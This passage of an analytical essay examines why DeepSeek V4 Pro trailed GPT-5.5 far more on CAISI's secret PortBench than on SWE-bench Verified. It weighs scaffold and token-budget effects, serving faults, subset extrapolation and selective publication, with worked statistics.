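The same corrections would give GPT-5.5 about 65% on SWE-bench Verified and 97% on PortBench. Graders that treat all models alike could therefore account for most of DeepSeek V4 Pro's drop, but only if GPT-5.5 is far better at the secret tasks than at the public ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro would still trail GPT-5.5 by 42 points on PortBench, compared with 6 on the public benchmark. Grading faults could explain the wider gap on PortBench only if they favoured GPT-5.5, for instance if PortBench compared error messages word for word and GPT-5.5 copied them more exactly.

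## The case that one side got more out of the model

Differences in elicitation could explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified but by 34 on PortBench. CAISI gave both models the same plain scaffold and token budget, but identical test conditions can hold one model back more than another.

### Settings that change a score

A few words in a prompt can change a model's ranking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, which asks only for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence score. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on three sets of problems, much like the other four models in CAISI's table. Without it, GLM-5.2 would have scored roughly 86% to 94% and come last on all three, assuming the other models' scores stayed the same.

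Prompts don't always have such an effect. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, the set of 198 science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions the differences were not statistically significant.

Scaffolds usually matter more for agents, because they determine which tools a model has and what happens to the older parts of a long conversation. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold shifted results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and that scaffolds especially affect weaker models. The format of the messages between scaffold and model can matter too. On tau-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated user, the developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one that most providers support.

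Token budgets are awkward to equalise because some models write much more than others. Suppose two agents attempt the same PortBench task, and each reads 1,000 new tokens of tool output per turn. One writes 2,000 tokens per turn and the other 4,000. The scaffold sends the whole conversation again on every turn, so the total input grows with the square of the number of turns. Under CAISI's weights, an agent that writes w tokens per turn has used about

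wT + 0.23 × 1,000T + 0.02 × (w + 1,000)T²/2

weighted tokens after T turns. The first agent reaches the limit of 1 million after about 149 turns and the second after about 105. If the port takes 120 turns, only the first agent will finish it, even if both know how.

### ARC-AGI-3: 70% or 100% for the same model

Some of the largest known effects of this sort come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The agent has to work out each game's rules and goal by making moves, and its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people.

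ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026. The list doesn't name the scaffold, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a "provider adapter" suited to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard scaffold. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* specifies the Semi-Private set for frontier models on its verified leaderboard. ARC Prize does not publish these tasks, but it has to send them to the developers' online services, under agreements that the developers will not keep the data.

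In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses "compaction", which summarises a conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much a model's score can depend on the test setup. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% in the official test. When OpenAI looked at its attempts, it found that the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, but without it Sol had to work out the game again on each move. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using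 about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize found something similar when it tested the next generation itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the Semi-Private set:

| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
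| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Going from low to maximum reasoning more than tripled the score in the standard scaffold, but the reasoning setting hardly mattered in the adapter. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so chance may have contributed to some of the differences, such as the model scoring higher with no reasoning than with a little. Higher spending does not explain the adapter's better score, since its best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. ARC Prize's policy also caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve of these runs cost more, so the cap cannot have limited Astra's score.

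Comparing scores from different scaffolds can be badly misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and admits that the outlet did too. Sol's score came from the standard scaffold, where Astra's best was 62.7%. About 55 points of the 92-point difference therefore remain when both models use the standard scaffold, and the other 37 come from switching Astra to the adapter.

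The standard scaffold also holds some models back more than others. This table combines Faisal's figures for the standard scaffold with the best scores that ARC Prize lists:

| Model | Standard scaffold | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard scaffold, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score overall. Gemini 4 Argon gains 48 points, while Fable 5.2 gains 16 or 17. Fable had less room to improve, but this explains only part of the difference, because the gains are also unequal in logits, at roughly 3.7 for Argon and 2.3 for Fable.

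A more elaborate scaffold can raise scores further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with their scaffold, Schema, compared with 13.3% in the official one. They did not change the model's weights. Schema has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Extra attempts also helped. If a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

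### A common scaffold or a tailored one

When OpenAI published its result in July, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings kept comparisons fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the two sides still disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. By September, ARC Prize had decided to report both kinds of result because they measure different things. Results from the standard scaffold compare models through the same minimal interface, while results from the adapter show how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

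There is a good case for the common scaffold. It is easier to reproduce, and a developer can't gain an advantage by assigning more engineers to the test. Tailoring a scaffold to each model also risks what Epoch AI calls hill-climbing on the evaluation, in which the scaffold gradually comes to fit the test. Some of the credit for a tailored result also belongs to whoever built the scaffold. For example, Zeng and colleagues, not GPT-5.6 Sol, decided that the model should write a program of each game's rules and test it. Similarly, ARC Prize treats results from a third scaffold, in which Astra could run its own code, as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

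Even a plain scaffold favors some models over others. Its designer has to decide whether it keeps the model's reasoning, how it presents the tools and what it does when the conversation gets too long. How well those choices suit a model depends on how its developer trained it. For example, discarding reasoning does little harm to a model that writes good notes, but a great deal to one that relies on having its earlier reasoning available. Brand made roughly this objection to CAISI's plain loop.

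The better approach depends on what the result is for. A company choosing a coding agent should test each model in the scaffold it would actually use. A government that wants to know how much damage an open-weight model could do needs to measure something close to the model's best performance, because anyone can download the weights and build a better scaffold later. A claim that one country's models are 8 months behind another's is harder to test, because it requires equal effort on every model. Engineers might have to spend the same time tuning each one on practice tasks that are not in the test.

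As a compromise, CAISI used one scaffold for all the models on PortBench but ran GLM-5.2 with the settings that Z.ai recommends, including those for maximum thinking and for preserving the model's internal reasoning. The fault that OpenAI found in the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold therefore probably did not affect GLM-5.2 on PortBench. CAISI also tested the American models with their system-level safeguards turned off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. It doesn't explain what its scaffold does when a conversation exceeds the model's memory, which could easily happen during a long port.

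### Kimi K3 and the 100-million-token limit

A joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to settle an objection about token budgets. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, had the model attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens.

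| Model | Average step reached | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not stated |

The objection is that a model that uses many tokens could hit the limit while still making progress. If so, Kimi K3 might have got past step 17 with a larger budget. The assessment gives the average at the limit but doesn't show how progress changed as the model used its tokens, or how many of the nine unfinished attempts used up their budget.

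A limit of 100 million tokens sounds generous, but the figure depends on what counts as a token. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British institute estimates that a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. That is only 85 cents per million tokens, which suggests that most of them are cheap re-reads of the earlier conversation. Suppose an agent writes 1 million tokens and takes in 99 million, of which 3 million are new. CAISI's PortBench formula would count this as

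1 + 0.23 × 3 + 0.02 × 99 ≈ 3.7 million

weighted tokens. The hacking budget would then be about four times the PortBench budget, not a hundred times.

AISI concedes part of the objection. Before it tested Kimi K3, it wrote that its setup "likely slightly underestimates open weight models' maximum capability" because it had not tried to optimise the setup for them. It was referring to GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI judged the underestimate to be slight but did not measure it, though some of its other results support that judgment.

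On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A stalled model is unlikely to get much further with more tokens. AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. If it lost track, a scaffold that handled long conversations better might help.

AISI also ran a set of 70 shorter hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as Opus 4.5. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task on a larger set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed model. The higher token limit therefore didn't noticeably change how far behind the open models were, at least on short tasks.

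Kimi K3 also did poorly on ExploitBench. The most capable models achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on this benchmark earlier in July, it limited each task to 300 messages but did not limit tokens. If the joint test used the same limit, long-windedness is a poor explanation for Kimi K3's result.

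An equal token budget is also very unequal in money. AISI's estimate for a 100-million-token run with DeepSeek V4 Pro is $1.19, so the price of a single Opus run would buy about 70 attempts. Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. If Kimi K3 really completes the attack one time in ten, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in nine tries is

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61%,

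about the same as one attempt by a leading American model. One success in ten is thin evidence for the true rate, though, and a real attacker might not get nine tries. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Signs of a handicap

If a token limit lowered a model's score, the score should still be rising when the tokens run out. An evaluator can check this by plotting the average score against tokens used, as AISI did for GLM-5.2. Many attempts should also stop at the limit with the work unfinished, and relatively few should end with the agent submitting a wrong answer. On PortBench, an unfinished port might pass the hidden tests for the features the agent had reached and fail the rest. But a weak agent can also use up its tokens without making progress, so the evaluator would have to give the unfinished attempts more tokens and see whether they succeed.

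The sign of a poorly suited scaffold is instead that the gap between models shrinks when each model gets a better one. This is informative only if the scores stay well below 100%. In the ARC-AGI-3 results above, the gap between Fable 5.2 and Argon fell from 31 points to almost nothing, but both models were close to the maximum by then.

If elicitation explains all of CAISI's result, a better setup would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's PortBench score by 27 points more than GPT-5.5's, narrowing the gap to the 7 points seen on SWE-bench Verified. Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that one model can gain that much more than another. However, those games depend heavily on remembering what happened many moves ago, while an agent that forgets part of a port can reread the files. On SWE-bench Verified, which is closer to PortBench, changing the scaffold affected GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking by fairly similar amounts.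 The elicitation explanation also requires the setup to have held back GLM-5.2 about as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the models come from different companies.

A smaller effect is quite plausible. CAISI suspects that its prompt, scaffold and token budget lower its SWE-bench Verified scores. PortBench tasks are probably longer, which gives an agent more chances to run out of tokens or lose track of its work. CAISI has not published PortBench scores with other token budgets or scaffolds, or said how many attempts reached the token limit.

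## The case that the evaluator made a mistake

CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, but it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on servers it set up itself. A fault in those servers would have lowered the scores of both Chinese models without affecting the American ones. That is close to the pattern on PortBench, where both Chinese models scored in the low forties. GLM-5.2's similar drop therefore doesn't rule out a server fault.

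### Faults in serving a model

Whoever runs an open model has to load the weights onto suitable hardware, format each prompt the way the model expects and pass on the right settings. Epoch AI tested how much this matters by running five open models on GPQA-Diamond through several hosting companies, keeping everything else the same. Every model's score varied from host to host.

Some hosts rejected requests because too many arrived at once. For this experiment, Epoch AI retried each question up to three times, then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer, which lowered those hosts' scores substantially. Other hosts cut answers off below the token limit they advertised. When Epoch AI reached OpenAI's gpt-oss on Amazon's service through an intermediary, the reasoning setting never reached the model, so it performed the same at low, medium and high effort. In a table of averages, each of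 these faults would look like a weaker model.

CAISI ran the models itself instead of relying on hosting companies, so it was responsible for setting them up correctly. Its GLM-5.2 assessment is dated just 22 days after the model's release, and Epoch AI notes that new models often have bugs that people fix over time. CAISI used a version of GLM-5.2 that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users.

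### What reproducing a published score rules out

CAISI checked its servers by reproducing the developers' published GPQA-Diamond scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.2's published score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. It wrote that the check was meant "to rule out the presence of inference or configuration errors".

The check does catch serious faults, because a model with damaged weights, no reasoning or a very low token limit would do visibly worse on hard science questions. It can miss smaller ones. CAISI's score for DeepSeek V4 Pro was 90.4%, with a standard error of 2.1 points, so a fault that lowered the score by 3 points could look like chance variation. Agreement on GPQA-Diamond is also common. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that published scores for eight leading models were all within 3 points of its own, but warned that this might not hold for other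 benchmarks.

The bigger limitation is that a GPQA-Diamond question takes a single reply, while a port might take a hundred. Suppose a server garbles one reply in 200. On GPQA-Diamond this would cost about half a point, and nobody would notice. The chance of at least one garbled reply in a 100-turn port is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

Suppose that DeepSeek V4 Pro should have scored 71% on PortBench, 7 points behind GPT-5.5, the same gap as on SWE-bench Verified. If every garbled reply ruined a port, the model's score would fall to 43%, almost exactly what CAISI measured. So a fault too rare to show up on GPQA-Diamond could in principle explain the whole result. Other faults cannot occur on GPQA-Diamond, such as tool requests that the scaffold fails to read or errors that appear only in very long conversations.

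In practice, an agent usually recovers from one bad reply, because the scaffold calls the model again. SWE-bench Verified provides stronger evidence against this kind of fault, since agents use tools there too and CAISI ran it in the same scaffold. If each repair took 30 turns, the same fault would have ruined 14% of them, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's true score would be about 86% instead of 74%. That would put it above GPT-5.5, which is hard to believe because DeepSeek itself placed the model 3 to 6 months behind the leaders. This test would not detect a fault that appears only in very long runs.

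SWE-bench Verified would also make a better reproduction check than GPQA-Diamond, but CAISI already attributes its scores there being lower than other evaluators' to its test setup. That is probably right, but a serving fault could also lower the scores and be mistaken for an effect of the setup. CAISI could check for such a fault by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified twice in its own scaffold, once on its own servers and once through DeepSeek's service. The tasks are already public, so this wouldn't leak anything.

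### Crashed environments and missing runs

The computer on which the agent works can fail as well. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose makers recommend an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system had been killing any task that exceeded its allowance even for a moment, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six resource limits, including these three:

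| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Most of the tasks that crashed under the strict memory limit would have failed anyway, so the number of crashes overstates how much the limit lowered the score. Once the agent had more than three times the recommended memory, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. A memory limit can also hurt one model more than another. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages and run out of memory before they write any of the solution, while others write the mathematics from scratch and are unaffected.

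Increasing memory fivefold raised SWE-bench scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. PortBench may be more sensitive to memory than SWE-bench, since compiling a large program can take a lot of it. CAISI has not published the limits of its machines. But DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 27 points more on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, over four times the largest effect that Anthropic found.

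When a run produces no result, the evaluator has to leave it out or count it as a failure. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with its infrastructure. A model that solved 330 of them would score 69% if the evaluator left out the other 23 problems, and 66% if it counted them as failures. Counting missing runs as failures would lower DeepSeek V4 Pro's PortBench score from 71% to 44% only if 38% of its runs were missing, and CAISI would probably have noticed a gap that large.

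CAISI's standard errors do suggest that some of DeepSeek V4 Pro's results are incomplete. For the other four models in the July table, the errors on SWE-bench Verified are what the usual formula gives for 489 problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro's error of 2.8 points is too large for that. It implies about

0.736 × 0.264 / 0.028² ≈ 248

problems, or half the benchmark. On PortBench, its error is 5.4 points and GLM-5.2's is 4.5, although the two models had similar scores. CAISI acknowledges that it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond. It may have run only part of the two software benchmarks as well, unless it calculated these errors differently. In that case, the ceiling of 84 tasks derived earlier applies only to the PortBench tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted. GLM-5.2's figures would allow up to about 120 in the whole suite.

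A partial run doesn't bias the scores if the evaluator picks the tasks at random. If the missing tasks were ones where the run crashed or took too long, the remaining tasks would probably be easier than average. DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores would then be too high, not too low.

### Scores filled in from a subset

CAISI extrapolated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond from the challenges that the model attempted. With its ability θ estimated from those challenges and each difficulty δ from other models' results, the natural formula is

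score = (number solved + sum of σ(θ − δ) over the unattempted challenges) / 285.

The formula assumes that one number describes a model's hacking ability. Suppose half the challenges involve websites and half involve compiled programs, and other models find both equally hard. Suppose also that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 50% of the website challenges and 20% of the compiled-program ones, so its true score is 35%. If only a fifth of the challenges it attempts involve websites, it will solve 26% of those it attempts, and the formula will predict about 26% for the full set. That estimate is about 9 points too low, and a larger subset with the same imbalance would not correct it.

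CAISI has not published the size of the subset, how it chose the challenges, or whether it estimated θ from the hacking challenges alone. If CAISI used all its benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro's poor results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 would have lowered its hacking score too, and the three low scores would not be independent evidence of weakness. Even so, adding 9 points to the published 32% would leave DeepSeek V4 Pro behind Opus 4.6, which scored 46%.

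CAISI was more cautious with GPT-5.4 mini, leaving its ARC-AGI-2 score blank after technical problems with the run. But it mislabelled the PortBench scores. In May, CAISI described every figure in its table as the percentage of tasks solved, although it noted on the same page that PortBench uses continuous scoring. A reader who trusted the label would think that DeepSeek V4 Pro had completed 44% of the ports.

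### How a mistake and a scaffold shared one gap

Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench shows how hard it can be to measure the effect of a mistake. The original score came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project at Princeton that tests many models in standard scaffolds. In December 2025, HAL's Sayash Kapoor published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which splits the gain into two steps. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the same scores:

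| Test | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| HAL's standard scaffold | 42% | – |
| Claude Code as the scaffold | 78% | 36 points |
| Claude Code, with corrected grading | 95% | 17 points |

The 36 points are a matter of elicitation, since HAL had deliberately used one scaffold for all models, but the 17 points came from mistakes. HAL's researchers had run each task by hand three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. With three runs, this interval extends about 5 standard deviations either side of the average. When all three runs gave identical results, the standard deviation was zero and the interval had no width, so the grader rejected answers for tiny numerical differences. Some other tasks had ambiguous instructions. HAL regraded eight tasks by hand and removed a ninth, whose data was no longer online.

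How much of the gain each cause explains depends on which change came first. Correcting the grading helps only on tasks that the agent actually solved, and Opus 4.5 probably solved fewer of the eight regraded tasks in the old scaffold. If it solved two, for example, correcting the grading first would have raised its score from 42% to only about 47%. The grading mistakes would then account for about 5 points of the same total gain instead of 17, and the new scaffold would account for the other 48. Dividing DeepSeek V4 Pro's 30-point drop among several causes raises the same problem.

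HAL had missed the errors partly because the best agents scored only about 20% when it built the benchmark. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the HAL team, found them when he ran the benchmark with Claude Code and studied the failures. HAL confirmed his findings in three days. Outsiders cannot check PortBench for errors in this way.

### Which results reach the public

An evaluator can run every test correctly and still mislead people by publishing only some of the results. In August 2026, Representative Ro Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain press reports that CAISI "was blocked from publishing model assessment reports". The letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), cites two news outlets. One article, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, states that the administration stopped publication in June but gives no source.

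The other is a Wall Street Journal story by Amrith Ramkumar from 9 June, which a letter from Senator Ted Budd (Budd, 2026) also cites. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal's unnamed sources said that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented a new executive order on AI. CAISI was expected to continue testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda, which neither confirms nor denies the instruction to pause.

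If CAISI paused publication, there were exceptions. It released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and the UK AISI / CAISI report on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. Both are about Chinese models. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also told the AP that the White House wanted the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear this could alter or mute findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

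CAISI's commitment to a fixed set of benchmarks doesn't prevent selective release, because the agency could still withhold a whole report. Suppose an evaluator tests five foreign models, each of which is really 10 points behind a domestic rival, and each measured gap has a standard error of 7 points. If officials release only the report with the largest gap, that gap will average about

10 + 1.16 × 7 ≈ 18 points,

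where 1.16 is the expected value of the largest of five draws from a standard normal distribution. Every figure in the report would be honest. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to name the models in advance and promise to publish all the results.

CAISI also changed its set of benchmarks between reports. In July, it added ExploitBench and dropped ARC-AGI-2 without explaining why. DeepSeek V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with a model about 6 months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro level with one about 8 months older. Some of the apparent progress from 8 months to 6 could come from dropping ARC-AGI-2.

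CAISI's parent department has an obvious interest in the results. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" (MLex, *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds*, 2025). Yet some of CAISI's omissions favour Chinese developers. Dropping ARC-AGI-2 probably helped GLM-5.2. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* listed censorship among the risks of DeepSeek's models in 2025, but the GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on censorship, and Khanna complains about the missing results in his letter.

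Selective release cannot have caused DeepSeek V4 Pro's 30-point drop, because withholding other reports does not change its two scores. It could affect how unusual the drop looks, because CAISI has published PortBench scores for only seven of the 35 models in its ability estimates.

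## What published scores alone can decide

DeepSeek reports that V4 Pro scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI measured 43.8% on PortBench. A reader who compares these two numbers is changing the evaluator and the tasks at the same time. CAISI's own score on SWE-bench Verified, 73.6%, separates the two changes:

80.6 − 43.8 = (80.6 − 73.6) + (73.6 − 43.8) = 7.0 + 29.8.

The first bracket is the *evaluator step*, in which two organisations test the same model on the same public benchmark. A memorised answer helps the model in both tests, so contamination largely cancels out, as does the kind of task. The remaining explanations for a gap between the two scores are elicitation, differences in how each side set up the grading, and evaluator error.

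The second bracket is the *suite step*, in which one evaluator tests the model on a public and a secret benchmark. The difference between the two scores mainly reflects contamination, the kind of task and the grader, but it can also include other causes, such as a token limit that only long jobs reach or a server fault that only long runs trigger.

An outsider can then check whether other models lose as much in the suite step. If they do, there is no need for an explanation that applies to DeepSeek alone.

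### The evaluator step: 80.6% to 73.6%

DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a test setup about as plain as CAISI's, in which the model had only a command line and a file-editing tool. DeepSeek also got its 80.6% with a simple loop, which weakens Brand's objection that such a loop holds the model back, at least for bug repair.

DeepSeek allowed longer runs than CAISI did. Its limits were 500 steps and a conversation of 512,000 tokens, while CAISI's limit was 500,000 weighted tokens. Suppose an agent writes 4,000 tokens and reads 1,000 new ones on each turn. It would reach CAISI's limit after about 66 turns and DeepSeek's after about 102. Most repairs probably need fewer turns than either limit allows, so the difference in limits might explain a few of the 7 points but is unlikely to explain all of them.

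Grading probably doesn't explain the gaps. CAISI describes its SWE-bench Verified score as the percentage of relevant tests passed, which sounds like partial credit, but its standard errors fit the usual all-or-nothing rule. For GLM-5.2, that rule gives a standard error of √(0.753 × 0.247/489) ≈ 2.0 points, exactly as published, and partial credit would normally give a smaller one. Partial credit would also have raised CAISI's scores, not lowered them. CAISI used 489 of the 500 problems, but leaving out the other 11 would lower DeepSeek V4 Pro's score only from 80.6% to 80.2%, even if the model had solved all of them.

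DeepSeek tested the model at three levels of reasoning. With reasoning turned off, it scored 73.6%, the same as CAISI measured at the maximum level, but the match is most likely a coincidence. CAISI's servers clearly did not drop the model's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, the science questions CAISI used to check them. DeepSeek reports 72.9% there without reasoning and 90.1% at the maximum, and CAISI got 90.4%. Losing the reasoning only in agent tasks is harder to rule out. *DeepSeek-V4* warns that some scaffolds pass tool results to the model as if a user had typed them, and that the model may then lose its earlier reasoning. However, CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings for preserving internal reasoning.

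Even a complete loss of reasoning would be a poor explanation for the PortBench result. On the four public programming benchmarks where DeepSeek tested V4 Pro as an agent, turning reasoning off lowered its scores by 3 to 9 points, far less than the 27 extra points it lost to GPT-5.5 on PortBench.

Some of the 7-point gap may be due to chance. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 3.3 points, so the gap is roughly two standard errors. Opus 4.6's scores differ by less: *DeepSeek-V4* lists it at 80.8%, probably Anthropic's own figure, and CAISI measured 79%. CAISI's setup may therefore have lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by about 5 points more than Opus 4.6's, but a difference of that size could also be due to chance.

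Suppose the difference is real, and each model lost as many logits on PortBench as on SWE-bench Verified. The losses there were 0.40 logits for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.11 for Opus 4.6. Restoring them would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro from 44% to 54% on PortBench and Opus 4.6 from 60% to 63%, shrinking the gap between them from 16 points to 9. Elicitation and error could therefore matter a lot when comparing these two models, even though the evaluator step is much smaller than the other step.

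### The suite step for seven models

CAISI has published scores on both software benchmarks for seven models. CAISI has not compared the models' drops in logits, so the last three columns of this table are calculated from its scores. The figures for the two models marked with an asterisk come from the May table, and the rest are from July.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Drop in logits | Standard error | Implied inflation for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
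|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 0.18 | 0.19 | 25 points |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 0.76 | 0.22 | 11 points |
| Opus 4.6* | 79% | 60% | 0.92 | about 0.20 | 7 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% | 1.27 | 0.26 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini* | 73% | 41% | 1.36 | about 0.21 | none |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 1.45 | 0.21 | none |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 1.48 | 0.21 | none |

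To convert a standard error from percentages to logits, one divides it by p(1 − p), where p is the score. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, combining the errors on the two benchmarks gives

√((0.028/0.194)² + (0.054/0.246)²) ≈ 0.26.

CAISI did not report error estimates for individual benchmarks in May. The two approximate figures assume 489 public problems and the same PortBench error as a model with a similar score.

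DeepSeek V4 Pro's drop is the median of the seven models. Two of the three models that fell further are American. Its drop gives no reason to assume contamination specific to DeepSeek.

But the gap depends on the model. A chi-squared test checks whether the drops differ by more than their errors allow. If the five models with published errors all had the same true drop, the statistic would exceed 9.5 only one time in 20. It is about 30. This calculation uses the formula for independent errors, but the models faced largely the same tasks, so the differences between them should be less noisy than that formula implies.

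Most of the variation comes from GPT-5.5, whose score hardly fell. The other six models are compatible with a single drop of about 1.2 logits (the statistic is 9.7, and the threshold for six models is 11.1), so a benchmark that is harder by the same amount for every model could explain their results. GPT-5.5 may be unusually good at porting, the plain scaffold may suit it, or its public score may be less inflated than the others. The published scores are consistent with all three explanations.

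The reversed ranking of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 supports the same conclusion. Opus 4.8 leads by about 2.6 standard errors on the public benchmark and trails by about 3.6 on PortBench, so neither luck nor a change in difficulty explains the reversal well. Both models are American, so the developer's country doesn't explain it either.

Apart from that reversal, the benchmarks agree fairly well. The rank correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of well-known benchmarks. The gap between 0.93 and 0.73 is weak evidence, because there are only seven models and several are nearly tied. Still, PortBench doesn't seem to rank the models in an unusual order.

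DeepSeek also has a small secret suite. Its engineers contributed about 200 real programming jobs, in languages including Rust and C++, and the company kept 30 of them. V4 Pro passed 67%, compared with 70% for Anthropic's older Opus 4.5 without its extended thinking mode and 80% for the best model in the comparison. With only 30 tasks, the standard error of V4 Pro's score is nearly 9 points, so this is weak evidence. Still, DeepSeek had no reason to make V4 Pro look bad, and the model scored below the leaders.

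### How much inflation remains possible

An ordinary drop is compatible with a good deal of contamination. To see how much, suppose DeepSeek V4 Pro's PortBench score is a fair measure of its ability, and that without inflation it would have dropped by the same number of logits as a reference model. Its uninflated public score would then be

σ(logit of its PortBench score + the reference model's drop).

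With Opus 4.6 as the reference, adding 0.92 to DeepSeek V4 Pro's PortBench score of −0.25 logits gives 0.67, or 66%. CAISI measured 74%, so about 7 points would be inflation. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for each model, and the inflation ranges from none to 25 points.

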